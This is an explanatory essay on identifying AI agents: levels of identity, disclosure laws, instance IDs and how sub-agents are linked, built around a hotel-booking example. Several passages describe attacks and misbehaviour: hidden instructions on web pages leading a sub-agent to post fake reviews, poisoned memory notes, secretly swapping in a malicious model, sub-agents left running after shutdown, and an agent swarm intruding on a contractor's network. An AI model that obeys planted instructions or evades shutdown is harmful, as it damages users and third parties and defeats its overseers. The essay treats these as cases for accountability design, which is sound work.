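# Levels of Identity for AI Agents and the Safety Goals That Need Them

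## What it means to identify an AI agent

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions through tools or online services with little step-by-step human direction. Agents book travel, write and run code, send email and buy things. Identifying an agent means using a record or a proof to connect it, or something it did, to a particular entity. A shop may want that connection before it accepts an order, and an investigator may want it months after a break-in.

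Identifying an AI agent is difficult because several entities are behind almost every action. Someone requested the action, and an organization runs the software, often on another company's model and possibly in thousands of simultaneous copies. Any of these could be the answer to "whose agent was that?", and different parties hold the records for each. Engineers have not settled their own vocabulary either. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reported on a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, where participants discussed an existing login standard. Flanagan conceded that the field has been imprecise about the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it.

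### One hotel booking, link by link

Suppose Ruth asks a travel assistant from an imaginary start-up, Wayfare, for a hotel room in Lyon under €120 a night. Wayfare runs the agent on rented cloud servers. The model that chooses the agent's next step belongs to OpenAI, and Wayfare's software calls it over the internet. The agent opens a hotel's website, compares prices and asks for a room.

Ruth is the directing person, the human whose instructions the agent follows. Wayfare is the deployer (some sources say "operator"), which runs the agent and can stop it. OpenAI is the model provider. The hotel is the counterparty, meaning any website, service, person or other agent that the agent deals with. Ruth is probably also the principal, meaning whoever is legally responsible for what the agent does, but if she were booking for her employer, the principal might be the employer.

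Wayfare has the fullest records. It has Ruth's account, email address and card, and it can log whatever passes through the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that a deployer can generally see all of an agent's outputs, whereas an outside service sees only the ones that concern it. The deployer can also see the inputs, although it may choose not to store them to protect users' privacy. If Wayfare also logs which process handled which job, it can work out which running copy contacted the hotel. The cloud company that rents out the servers knows Wayfare as a customer but may know nothing about Ruth.

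OpenAI sees calls under Wayfare's API key, a secret string that a customer's software attaches to each request. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Ruth's name is in them only if Wayfare included it in the text it sent. Wayfare may also attach a code that stands for Ruth. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends such a "safety identifier" for products with individual users but does not require it. Anthropic has a similar field for its own models and asks customers to keep names, email addresses and phone numbers out of it.

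The hotel sees much less. It receives a web request from an IP address at a cloud company, along with a "user-agent" string that is meant to identify the browser, though the sender can set it to anything. The hotel may not realize that it is dealing with an agent. When the agent fills in the booking form, the hotel learns a guest's name, but anyone can type a name into a form, and this one wouldn't lead the hotel to Wayfare.

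Some agents give websites more identifying information. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for which OpenAI is both deployer and model provider, signs every request it sends. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists the three headers (short labelled fields in a web request) that carry the signature. One of them contains the address chatgpt.com, but none contains the user's name. The programmer Simon Willison found that ChatGPT's agent sent a site an ordinary user-agent string for Chrome on a Mac, along with another header indicating that the machine ran Linux. Only the signature header identified ChatGPT. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, names OpenAI as the operator in its directory entry *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, but classes access as "intermediary", which means that end users can control the agent. A hotel that receives such a request can therefore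 be confident that OpenAI operates the agent, and can guess that an unknown person was giving the instructions.

If Ruth instead has an account with the hotel and gives the agent her password, the hotel sees only Ruth. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this kind of credential sharing as already common. Sharing a password lets the agent impersonate its user, so the hotel's records don't show whether Ruth or the agent acted.

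### The four levels

A level of identity is the kind of entity that an identifier points to. The narrowest level is the instance, which is one running copy of an agent with its own context and history. In Ruth's case, it is the copy that looked for her room, as opposed to all the others Wayfare had running that evening. An identifier at the deployer level points to Wayfare. One at the model-provider level points to OpenAI, as it would for every other company that builds on the same model, and one at the directing-person level points to Ruth. AI disclosure, which tells the hotel only that an AI is on the line, identifies none of them.

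Identifying an AI agent at one level often doesn't identify it at the others. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner who lets an assistant speed up the home network. Three months later the FBI arrives because an agent in the resulting swarm has been using a defence contractor's access point. The logs contain an agent that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and no one claims it. They argue that it would be naive to infer that Anthropic ordered the intrusion. A user's malice or mistake is likelier, and the model's name doesn't show which user was responsible. Even the model is uncertain, because the agent reported the name itself. They call tying an AI's acts to a human "thin" identification, and telling the agents apart as agents "thick" identification, which they think is harder.

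*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides the subject differently, separating the model, the configured agent, the running process and the "delegated" identity, which is authority passed down from a human or an organization. It adds that delegated identity differs in kind from the other three, since any of them can carry it. This scheme sorts the technical objects that hold credentials. An investigator can question Wayfare or Ruth but not a configuration file, so sorting by who or what is at the end of the trail is better suited to questions of responsibility.

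### Who, proof of who, and what is allowed

Security engineers distinguish identification (a claim about who someone is) from authentication (proof of the claim) and authorization (what that party may do). In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what information an agent's identity has to include, what would count as strong authentication, and how an agent could prove its authority for one specific action.

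ChatGPT's signed requests show how identification, authentication and authorization differ. OpenAI keeps a private cryptographic key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on chatgpt.com. Its software signs each outgoing request with the private key, and the website fetches the public key to check the signature. A header containing the chatgpt.com address identifies the sender. An impostor can copy that header but cannot produce a valid signature without the private key, so the signature authenticates the sender. Neither establishes authorization, since the hotel may not admit agents at all, and a valid signature is no evidence that Ruth agreed to a €300 room. An IP address proves even less than a signature. According to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a guide for network administrators, an address from its published list indicates an OpenAI-operated network, "not a specific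 user or workspace".

An agent can also get access without proving its identity. An API key gives access to whoever holds it, so NIST warns that static keys do not prove identity. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity. A log entry made under a shared key could have come from anyone or anything that used the key, including someone who stole it.

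Flanagan points out that a service can verify that an agent is authorized to take an action without learning who authorized it. For example, the hotel could accept proof that a payment of up to €120 was approved without knowing that Ruth approved it.

The tools for this are most mature inside companies, where one employer issues the credentials and controls the systems that check them. Booth and colleagues limit their first project to that setting and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. From the hotel's perspective, Wayfare's agent is one of those external agents.

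### What "identified" leaves out

The statement "the agent was identified" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies which entity the trail leads to, who can see it, whether they see it at the time of the action or only later, and how strongly it has been verified. For the booking, these details differ considerably depending on the record.

| Record | Entity | Who sees it | When | Verification |
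|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a request from ChatGPT's browser | OpenAI, as deployer | Any website that checks | During the request | Cryptographic proof of the company |
| Safety identifier from Wayfare | One user, as a code | OpenAI | During the request | As good as Wayfare's sign-up checks |
| Guest name on the booking form | A person, supposedly Ruth | The hotel | During the booking | None, until a guest arrives with a passport |
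| Wayfare's internal logs | The instance and Ruth's account | Wayfare, and investigators who obtain them | Afterwards | As good as Wayfare's logging and sign-up checks |

Sign-up checks vary widely. OpenAI suggests that its customers link accounts to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook login, and adds that asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces risk further. Even complete records don't identify who is behind an agent if they lead only to a throwaway email address.

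Timing matters because records expire. If the hotel discovers a fraud in the sixth week, OpenAI's default logs have probably been deleted, and the hotel has to rely on whatever Wayfare kept. For some customers, OpenAI keeps no log of the conversation at all. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company stores neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI concedes in the same announcement that some serious risks may show up only across several interactions, while the safety systems then compatible with the arrangement looked at each interaction alone.

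### Linking an agent to someone without naming them

Much of the argument over agent identity depends on the difference between linking an agent to a person and disclosing who that person is. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define identity binding as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent, an instance or an action. They stress that the link "does not mean making the identity publicly visible". A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it for legal action, much as internet service providers hold subscriber records and can share them in a criminal investigation.

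The safety identifier already works roughly like this. OpenAI tells customers to hash the username or email address before sending it. A hash function turns this input into a string of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same string. There is no practical way to reverse the calculation, though someone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. OpenAI can therefore notice that one user keeps sending suspicious requests and report the string to Wayfare, which knows whose it is, without the hotel or the public learning anything.

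According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of China's national identity layer for agents, identity vendors treat "no anonymous agents" as the baseline, registering each agent and tying it to a verified human or organizational sponsor. The paper disputes the assumption that agents must be identifiable to be accountable. Accountable pseudonyms are the main alternative to identifying them.

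Identifying agents poses a greater privacy risk than ordinary web tracking. An observer of Ruth's browsing might learn that she looked at flights. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An identifier that followed the agent from site to site could let somebody piece together all of these details. Keeping the name with an intermediary reduces this exposure but does not remove it, since the intermediary has the data and attackers can steal it. Chan and colleagues also list doxxing and deterring whistleblowers among the drawbacks, and conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents.

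### Why safety depends on the level

The case for an elaborate AI agent identity system rests on three goals: tracing incidents to their source, detecting rogue agents (those acting outside the control or intent of anyone entitled to direct them), and making government oversight of agents possible. Smaller problems, such as sorting out one hotel bill, don't require such a system.

These goals bear on catastrophic risk mostly because agents act quickly and can be copied. Chan, Ezell and colleagues argue that an agent with no human in the loop can take many consequential actions before anyone notices, and that capable agents could help people without expertise acquire biological or chemical weapons. If investigators can trace such an attempt only to a deployer, the person responsible can open an account with another deployer. Agents can also start sub-agents, and in 2024 Chan, Ezell and colleagues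 knew of no method for determining when one had done so, so shutting down a rogue agent could leave its sub-agents running. Agents that share a model may also share its flaws, and a government that learns of a dangerous flaw from one deployer cannot warn the others unless someone knows who else uses the model.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* that investigators of a harmful act would have to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. They judged it too early to say whether the proposed identity schemes would work at scale. In May 2026, Singapore convened researchers, AI developers and government institutes, who made "traceable identity" one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, agents should have unique, verifiable identifiers, and credentials that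 are limited in scope and time and that they cannot pass on. These are meant to let counterparties check whom they are dealing with, investigators attribute actions afterwards, and someone intervene when a system malfunctions or does harm.

These functions do not all require the same level of identity. The hotel usually needs only Wayfare's identity and a payment that clears to decide whether to take the booking. Attribution after a fraud may have to reach Ruth, or stop at Wayfare if the agent ignored her instructions. Intervention requires a way to reach someone who can act in time. If a copy of the agent malfunctions at three in the morning and starts booking four hundred rooms, the hotel needs to contact Wayfare and identify the copy. Ruth's name would not help, because she is asleep and has no way to shut the copy down.

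Intervening at the wrong level also penalizes the wrong people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that, after suspicious activity, a customer may lose access to models that OpenAI rates as high or critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI may suspend the entire organization if the customer sends no identifiers for individual users. With identifiers, it may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, and it can do so without learning the user's name.

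## Saying that a counterpart is an AI, and saying who stands behind it

Suppose Wayfare's agent emails the hotel in Lyon about a late check-in and opens with "I am an AI assistant." The receptionist now knows that an AI wrote the email, but if four hundred more arrive overnight, that sentence won't help her find anyone who can stop them. An email signed "Ruth" gives her a name but leaves her unsure whether a person or a program wrote it.

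AI disclosure says that a counterpart is an AI, while identification connects it to someone responsible for it. Neither implies the other, and all four combinations occur. ChatGPT's cloud browser discloses what it is and can be traced to OpenAI. A social-media account can call itself a bot but be traceable only to a throwaway email address. The Markup, a non-profit news site, used crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) to study how Amazon ranks its own brands. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, those crawlers presented themselves to Amazon as ordinary Firefox browsers, so they didn't disclose that they were bots, although The Markup stood behind the investigation. Other scrapers hide both facts by combining a generic browser string with home internet addresses. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI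 scraping* (Brown, 2026) mentions this technique among publishers' complaints.

| | Someone answerable is identifiable | Nobody answerable is identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed as AI or a bot** | ChatGPT's cloud browser, whose signature leads to OpenAI | A self-declared bot account with a throwaway email address |
| **Not disclosed** | The Markup's crawlers, which posed as Firefox browsers for a named newsroom | A scraper with a generic browser string and home internet addresses |

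An agent that logs in with Ruth's password belongs in the same cell as The Markup's crawlers, because the hotel sees a customer it can hold accountable but doesn't know it is dealing with an AI.

### What the law asks for

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, so for Ruth's booking it is Wayfare, not OpenAI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of the same year, gave older systems until 2 December to put machine-readable marks on the content they generate, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. There is no grace period for telling people that they face an AI, and the maximum fine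 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Article 50(1) does not mention names. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also require agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The guidelines do not bind courts, and Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, another law firm's commentary, questions how far the Article's text supports this added requirement.

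Even on the European Commission's reading, the required name is the principal's, not the deployer's. The email would have to mention Ruth but could omit Wayfare, the party able to stop the agent. No one has to verify the name, either. The Commission offers verifiable credentials, such as attestations in the EU's digital identity wallets, as one possible means of disclosure.

The duty covers only contact with people. If Wayfare's agent exchanges data with the hotel's own booking agent and no person is meant to see the exchange, Article 50(1) requires nothing. Once a receptionist is reading, the agent must disclose that it is an AI in a form she can perceive, and machine-readable marks alone are not enough. If she asks whether she is talking to a machine, the provider must ensure she gets a truthful answer, according to DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026). The sentence "I am an AI acting for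 Ruth" would satisfy the duty even without proof, while ChatGPT's signature alone would not, although it proves that OpenAI runs the agent.

California requires less. Its bot law, which LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) summarizes, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability and does not have to give a name. An older telephone rule, which the California State Assembly lists in the same bill analysis, is stricter. Before an automatic dialling machine plays its recording, a live person must announce the name, address and telephone number of any business the call represents. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) proposed changes to the bot law, but a committee held back the bill in August 2025.

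A separate California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which simulate human-like social relationships. Operators must tell users that they are interacting with a chatbot and must report annually to state authorities (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). The law took effect in January 2026, and the reporting duty begins in July 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*). The state will learn who the operators are from the reports, but the notice to users need not name anyone. SB 243 also lets injured people sue (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). That right is useful only if the user can find the operator, which is easy with a branded app but could be hard with an anonymous one.

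Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill numbered H.R. 9915, on 23 July 2026, and Brown found it still in committee two months later. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. Publishers mainly want to stop companies from copying their articles for AI products, but the bill's definition of a bot explicitly includes AI agents.

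The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a stealth bot as one that visits a website "without prior disclosure of its identity and purpose". The bill would ban stealth bots only when they are sent in a manner likely to damage, impair or burden a site's technical or commercial operation. It would also prohibit intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI service, whether or not the disguise harms the site. The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could also sue.

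The bill calls for a bot to disclose its own "identity", but it's unclear whether the bot must also name its operator. The bill's only example of disclosure is a valid and accurate user-agent string, which any sender can forge. A scraper that identified itself as "PriceBot 2.0, collecting text for model training" might comply without revealing who operated it. ChatGPT's agent might fail to comply, since Willison found it sending an ordinary Chrome user-agent string alongside its signature.

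A bill passed by New York's legislature would make it illegal to crawl news websites without revealing who runs the crawler and every possible future use of the data, according to EFF, which opposes it. *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a coalition of civil-society groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill.

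### Proving that a human is there

A website can also guard against bots by asking visitors to prove that they are human. A personhood credential lets them do this without giving a name. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold a credential, then grants one. The holder's phone can then prove cryptographically that it has a valid credential from that issuer, without revealing which one. In a common design, the proof includes a code that stays the same each time the holder returns to a website but is different for every other website. This lets a website limit each person to one account, while preventing two websites from matching their records to track someone.

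Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that proof of personhood picks out a unique human anonymously but does not identify any AI system. The hotel would learn from a valid proof that a human is involved somewhere, but not that the human is Ruth. It would learn very little from a missing proof, since plenty of guests will have no credential. Ruth could also lend her credential to her agent, and the hotel would then have evidence of a human while dealing with software.

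Even if people lend their credentials to agents, someone with one credential cannot open separate accounts for a thousand agents without buying or borrowing other people's credentials. This limit would slow down a spam campaign, but it would not identify anyone for an investigator to question.

Chan and colleagues suggest letting an agent skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, if it presents an ID. The website could then use the ID to track and discourage abuse, and nobody would have to pretend that the agent was a person. Their proposal would still let agents without an ID use services, though perhaps at a limited rate for financial transactions.

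### What a label can do for safety

If every agent carried an honest AI label, a website could sort its traffic, for example by putting agents in a slower queue or keeping them away from the payment page during an attack. The label would be much less useful to an investigator tracing a break-in. A log entry reading "AI" would rule out a human at the keyboard, but the investigator would still need an IP address, an API key or a signature to trace the agent to a company. Chan and colleagues raised this objection to Article 50 two years before the article applied. They argued that people who know they are dealing with an AI may not know which one, whether it is unusually easy to hijack, or whom to pursue if it harms them.

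An AI label would not distinguish a rogue agent from an obedient one either, because both are AIs. If all agents were labelled, an unlabelled one could look suspicious, but only if the website could tell that it was an agent.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, explains that an agent working inside the user's own browser or phone may send the same cookies, account details and device signals as the user. Bot-detection software can sometimes infer from behaviour that a visitor is automated, but it cannot reliably tell whether the user authorized the agent's actions.

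Loosemore would have services check whatever evidence an agent presents and, for anything consequential, put limits on the action itself: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the account holder, a receipt and a way to undo the result. A hotel that makes Ruth confirm any booking of more than three rooms doesn't need to know whether she or her agent filled in the form. But the confirmation request has to reach her through a channel the agent doesn't control, and an agent with full access to her phone may control most of the available channels.

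Labels are slightly more useful for government oversight, because officials could count them. According to Loosemore, objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company offered an AI service for filing them, though such cases so far involve people using AI, not agents acting alone. Labels on the objections would show the municipality how much of the increase came from AI, but it would need to know which platform to contact to get a recurring error fixed.

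### When a bot has reason to hide

Some automated work fails if the bot announces itself. EFF recounts that ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, used a tool that simulated an ordinary Amazon customer and found that the site steered shoppers towards more expensive products. A researcher who suspects a shop of charging different people different prices may send automated requests from several locations, and Brown points out that announcing the experiment could change the prices under study. Security researchers who monitor the web for signs of attackers have similar reasons to stay anonymous. Disclosure also makes it easy to shut critics out. Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation on its platform.

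In an analysis of bot laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, Lamo and Calo (2019) warned that enforcing a labelling rule might unmask the person behind an account, even though the label itself does not. If the authorities accuse someone of running an unlabelled bot, for instance, that person may have to reveal their identity to show that a human wrote the posts.

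Publishers still have a real grievance. People Inc., a magazine publisher, went from blocking about 2,100 user agents to more than 30,000, and now blocks tens of millions of scrapes a day, according to Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* EFF accepts that crawlers can overload servers, but it blames their aggressiveness rather than their anonymity and prefers technical measures. This seems right for overload, since a website can slow down traffic without knowing who sent it. Technical measures are less help to a publisher that wants to know who is taking its articles, or to a hotel that has lost money and needs someone to bill.

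But someone can be held accountable for a bot even if the bot isn't labeled as one. The Markup hid its crawlers from Amazon, but Amazon could still complain to the organization or sue it. A researcher who doesn't work for a publicly known organization could give their name to a third party, which would release it only under set conditions. A visible code on every request would reveal the bot and spoil the audit, so the record of who runs it has to be kept elsewhere, for example by the company that rents out the crawler's server and IP address.

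People also disagree about who may open that record, and on what evidence. New York's bill would let websites get court orders that reveal who is using an unidentified crawler. EFF objects that websites could get these orders without evidence that the operator had broken the law. Requiring some evidence of harm first would address much of that objection and still let an injured website seek an order.

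This arrangement works better for bots that only read than for bots that act. An audit that loads a few thousand public pages can do little damage in the weeks a court may take to release a name. An agent that spends money or writes to strangers can do a good deal of damage in that time, and Chan and colleagues name financial transactions and contact with real people as settings where IDs seem most warranted. A researcher comparing the Lyon hotel's prices has a fair reason to hide the bot from the hotel, but if the bot starts booking rooms, the hotel needs someone it can reach that night.

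## The running instance

When the night porter in Lyon calls Wayfare about an agent that won't stop booking rooms, Wayfare's engineer has to find one running copy among thousands. The name "your travel assistant" doesn't help her, because every copy has it. She needs a label for the copy dealing with that hotel, and the porter has to be able to read it out over the phone.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues specify such a label. They define an instance of an AI system by its context window (the text the model can use when it produces its next output) and the user who started it. For most purposes, one chat session is one instance. An ID contains an identifier and some attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to the instance. An attribute is any information that might matter to someone dealing with the instance, such as its past incidents, the system's published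 documentation, the deployer's name, or the IDs of other instances it started.

Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with two parts, the first shared by every copy of a system and the second unique to one copy. Wayfare's might be "wayfare-4:7f3a91", which contains nothing that identifies Ruth. They think it may be right to attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system interacts with critical infrastructure.

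They draw the boundary around context and user because what one copy has read doesn't affect another, unless the two exchange messages or act on something they share, such as a bank account. If the copy in Lyon has picked up a malicious instruction, the hotel should distrust that copy, but an airline has no new reason to distrust the one booking somebody else's flight. The boundary doesn't have to match any division in the hardware. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues note that one chip may process several instances together, and they liken an instance to a process ID, the number an operating system gives each running program.

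### Where one instance ends and another begins

Ruth dislikes the assistant's first suggestion and presses the button for a new one. By the 2024 definition, she has created a second instance. The two versions share everything up to that point but don't affect each other afterwards, so each gets its own ID and a link to the common ancestor. If an agent keeps both versions running and each books a hotel, the separate IDs help people tell which version made which booking, though they seem pedantic for a chat. By contrast, Chan and colleagues tentatively let a saved conversation keep its old ID when it is reopened, since earlier incidents may help explain what it does next.

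Persistent memory is harder to fit into the definition of an instance. The working definition leaves it out, as a footnote acknowledges. An appendix replaces the context window with the whole interaction history, and the 2025 paper adds memory and the available tools. Suppose the assistant reads a web page on Monday that contains a planted instruction, and saves the instruction as a note about Ruth's preferences. On Thursday, a new session loads the note and follows the instruction. If each session is an instance, Thursday's log contains the note but not its source. If all sessions that share the memory are one instance, the source is easy to find, but a single ID stays linked to Ruth for as long as she keeps her account. It seems better to treat each session as a separate instance and have its ID list the stored memory it loaded and the session that wrote that memory. Chan and colleagues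 already include external memory among the possible attributes.

Wayfare might also switch models halfway through a job, perhaps to a cheaper one. The context and the user stay the same, so the instance does too, but the old model's test results no longer apply to it. Chan and colleagues would change the first half of the identifier, because they treat a system with a new model as a new system. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft technical standard, keeps the instance's identifier constant and names the model in a separate, optional field. The platform must update that information when it changes the agent's main model, but not when it sends a single step to another model. The server that issues access tokens (the digital passes an agent shows to services) cannot check that the platform did so, and a token that names the old model stays valid until it expires.

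A dishonest operator could exploit this by building a good reputation under a valid identifier and then secretly swapping in a malicious model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack and proposes tying the identity to a hash of the model and checking whether the agent's measured behaviour still fits it. The behaviour check would have to tolerate a lot of innocent variation, since two instances of the same model can behave very differently under different instructions.

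Copying an agent and its context for a second user creates a new instance linked to the original, but the link depends on the deployer noticing the copying. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new session, for example, Wayfare's software will treat it as a fresh start. Wayfare could look for similar inputs across a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses.

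The definition sets no minimum lifespan. An agent that exists for 40 milliseconds to check one price has a context and a user, so it counts, but giving it an ID is awkward. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar is a poor fit for agents that people can fork, clone and retire at machine speed. They propose that each agent derive its identifier from its own cryptographic key, which requires nobody's permission. McGuinness forbids such identifiers because platforms routinely replace keys, and each replacement would look like a new agent and break the audit trail. That objection hardly applies to an agent that disappears before anyone would change its key. But nobody can look up an identifier that no registrar issued, so Ramil and colleagues add a separate link to a human owner.

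A platform might give a whole pool of short-lived agents one ID, but McGuinness warns that services then couldn't tell the agents apart. Trying to stop such an agent is usually pointless because it finishes so quickly. The token in the draft's worked example lasts 30 minutes, 45,000 times as long as the 40-millisecond agent. By the time anyone reads the ID, it is useful only for finding the right log, so how long Wayfare keeps the log matters more than how fast it can revoke the token.

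### The software and the copy

OAuth is a standard that lets people give one application access to their account on another without sharing their password. It identifies each application by a string called a client_id. An agent platform typically registers once and runs all its agents under the same client_id, so the services they visit can't tell one session from another. *Client instances are actors not new clients* describes a company that knows its planning agent acted for Alice, but not which running copy acted or whether that copy started a compromised sub-agent. The company therefore doesn't know whether to cut off one copy or all of them.

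Engineers argued about the same distinction in 2013, but with the opposite worry. The OAuth working group was designing a way for applications to register themselves automatically, which could give every copy its own client_id. In *Charter* (2013), a message to the group's mailing list, Phil Hunt of Oracle complained that administrators would no longer be able to tell which copies were the same program, and so would struggle to block a faulty application everywhere at once. Justin Richer of MITRE said that a "client" had always meant a particular copy of the code. Mike Jones of Microsoft pointed out that the standard had no concept of a client instance, and thought the group would need a new mandate to add one.

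Hunt feared losing track of the program, but a service that deals with today's agent platforms can't tell which copy of the program it is dealing with. Investigators need identifiers for both the program and the copy, because a flaw in Wayfare's code affects every copy, while a planted instruction may affect only one.

The OAuth group has still not settled the matter. At a June meeting, someone asked whether the group could simply adopt the identities that a neighbouring group, WIMSE, is developing for software workloads (IETF, 2026). The two groups held a joint session on client identifiers at the November meeting that Flanagan described. Flanagan asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent that another agent has created, and doubts that everyone in a transaction needs every answer.

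McGuinness's proposal keeps the client_id and adds a second identifier for the instance. An "attester", typically the platform's own control software, vouches for each new instance and issues its identifier. The identifier must be unique, stay the same for the instance's whole life, and not be reassigned while anyone might still need it for an audit. A service that receives the agent's token can then tell that the request was made for Alice, and by which instance on which platform. It can slow down one runaway session without affecting the platform's other agents.

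If the platform vouches for its own agents, however, the identifier is only as reliable as the platform's records. The proposal is also at an early stage. McGuinness submitted it as an individual, and a successor has already replaced the more general draft it builds on, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026).

### One instruction, 200 hotels

If each sub-agent's ID links to the ID of the agent that started it (its ancestor), an investigator can trace any sub-agent (a descendant) back to the original agent. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several sub-agents, possibly at different deployers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call, and the police follow the links to the original agent and its user. They concede that the police might identify the agent and user through IP addresses anyway, in which case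 the IDs would only save time.

McGuinness builds the link into the access token. A sub-agent that needs its own token presents its own evidence of identity, and the issuing server includes the parent's entry in the new token. A compromised agent therefore remains visible in the tokens of all its descendants, so "spawning cannot be used to shed identity." This holds only while every server in the chain follows the draft. If a sub-agent runs on another company's platform, the link depends on what the two companies have agreed.

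Ruth is now planning a wedding and asks Wayfare's assistant to find 30 rooms for a weekend in June. The assistant starts 200 sub-agents and gives each one a hotel to contact. It words the task badly, so they all reserve rooms when they should only have asked for a price, and 6,000 rooms become unavailable. Each hotel sees a single reservation for 30 rooms, which is unremarkable for a wedding. Sub-agent 137 also follows an instruction hidden on its hotel's website and posts 5,000 fake reviews on a travel site.

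What investigators can learn from the records of the hotels and the travel site depends on how Wayfare labelled the agents.

| | Linked IDs | Unlinked IDs | One key for parent and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the 200 reservations belong together? | Yes, they share a parent | Unclear, although all lead to Wayfare | Yes, they share a key |
| Which copy posted the reviews? | Sub-agent 137 | Sub-agent 137 | Any of 201 |
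| Which copy started the job? | The parent | Unknown | Any of 201 |
| What can Wayfare cut off? | One copy, or the parent and all its descendants | One copy at a time | All 201 or none |

Even with unlinked IDs, Wayfare may be able to fill the gaps from its own logs if it recorded which copy started which. If half the sub-agents had run at another deployer, as in the scam-call case, investigators would need both companies' records and some way to match them. Linked IDs make this much easier. Wayfare's engineer can also use the links as a list of what to shut down besides the parent, though the links don't stop anything by themselves.

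In China's national identity layer for agents, sub-agents that use their parent's connection software also inherit its key. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* lists as a limitation that no one can then distinguish a sub-agent's signature from its parent's. This could be a serious limitation for Ruth. Records showing that sub-agent 137 alone posted reviews, right after reading a particular web page, would support her claim that she never asked for them. With a shared key, the records couldn't show whether the sub-agent posted the reviews or the parent did so on her orders.

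Linked IDs also reduce privacy. If the hotels can see the parent's ID, any two that compare records will discover that the same customer is shopping around. Wayfare could avoid this by showing each hotel only the sub-agent's ID and keeping the links in its own records for investigators. Chan and colleagues describe this kind of selective disclosure, and caution that it is hard to stop information from spreading once someone has it. Selective disclosure looks like the best arrangement for the wedding, as long as Wayfare keeps the records and hands them over when it should.

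Some engineers want to reconstruct more than the family tree. Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) proposed an IETF session on auditing agents that act for people across several services and organizations. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) aims to make the whole chain recoverable, from the user's intent to the agents' actions, even if the delegation changes along the way. That would show whether Ruth asked for reservations or only for prices. It would also record her intentions, which Flanagan considers the most revealing part of agent traffic.

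### How finely to record

An ID is useful to an investigator only if someone recorded it when the agent acted. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* uses the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a verified, lasting record tied to an agent's identity. The designers of an identity system can enlarge or shrink this set. With no recording, the hotel has only its ordinary web logs. With per-session recording, the agent proves its identity once, when it connects, so the hotel can show that the agent was there but has weaker evidence of each action. Per-call recording requires a fresh proof with every request that matters, such as a reservation. Per-message recording adds a signature to each message within the session, so the hotel could prove that the agent wrote "we accept the cancellation terms".

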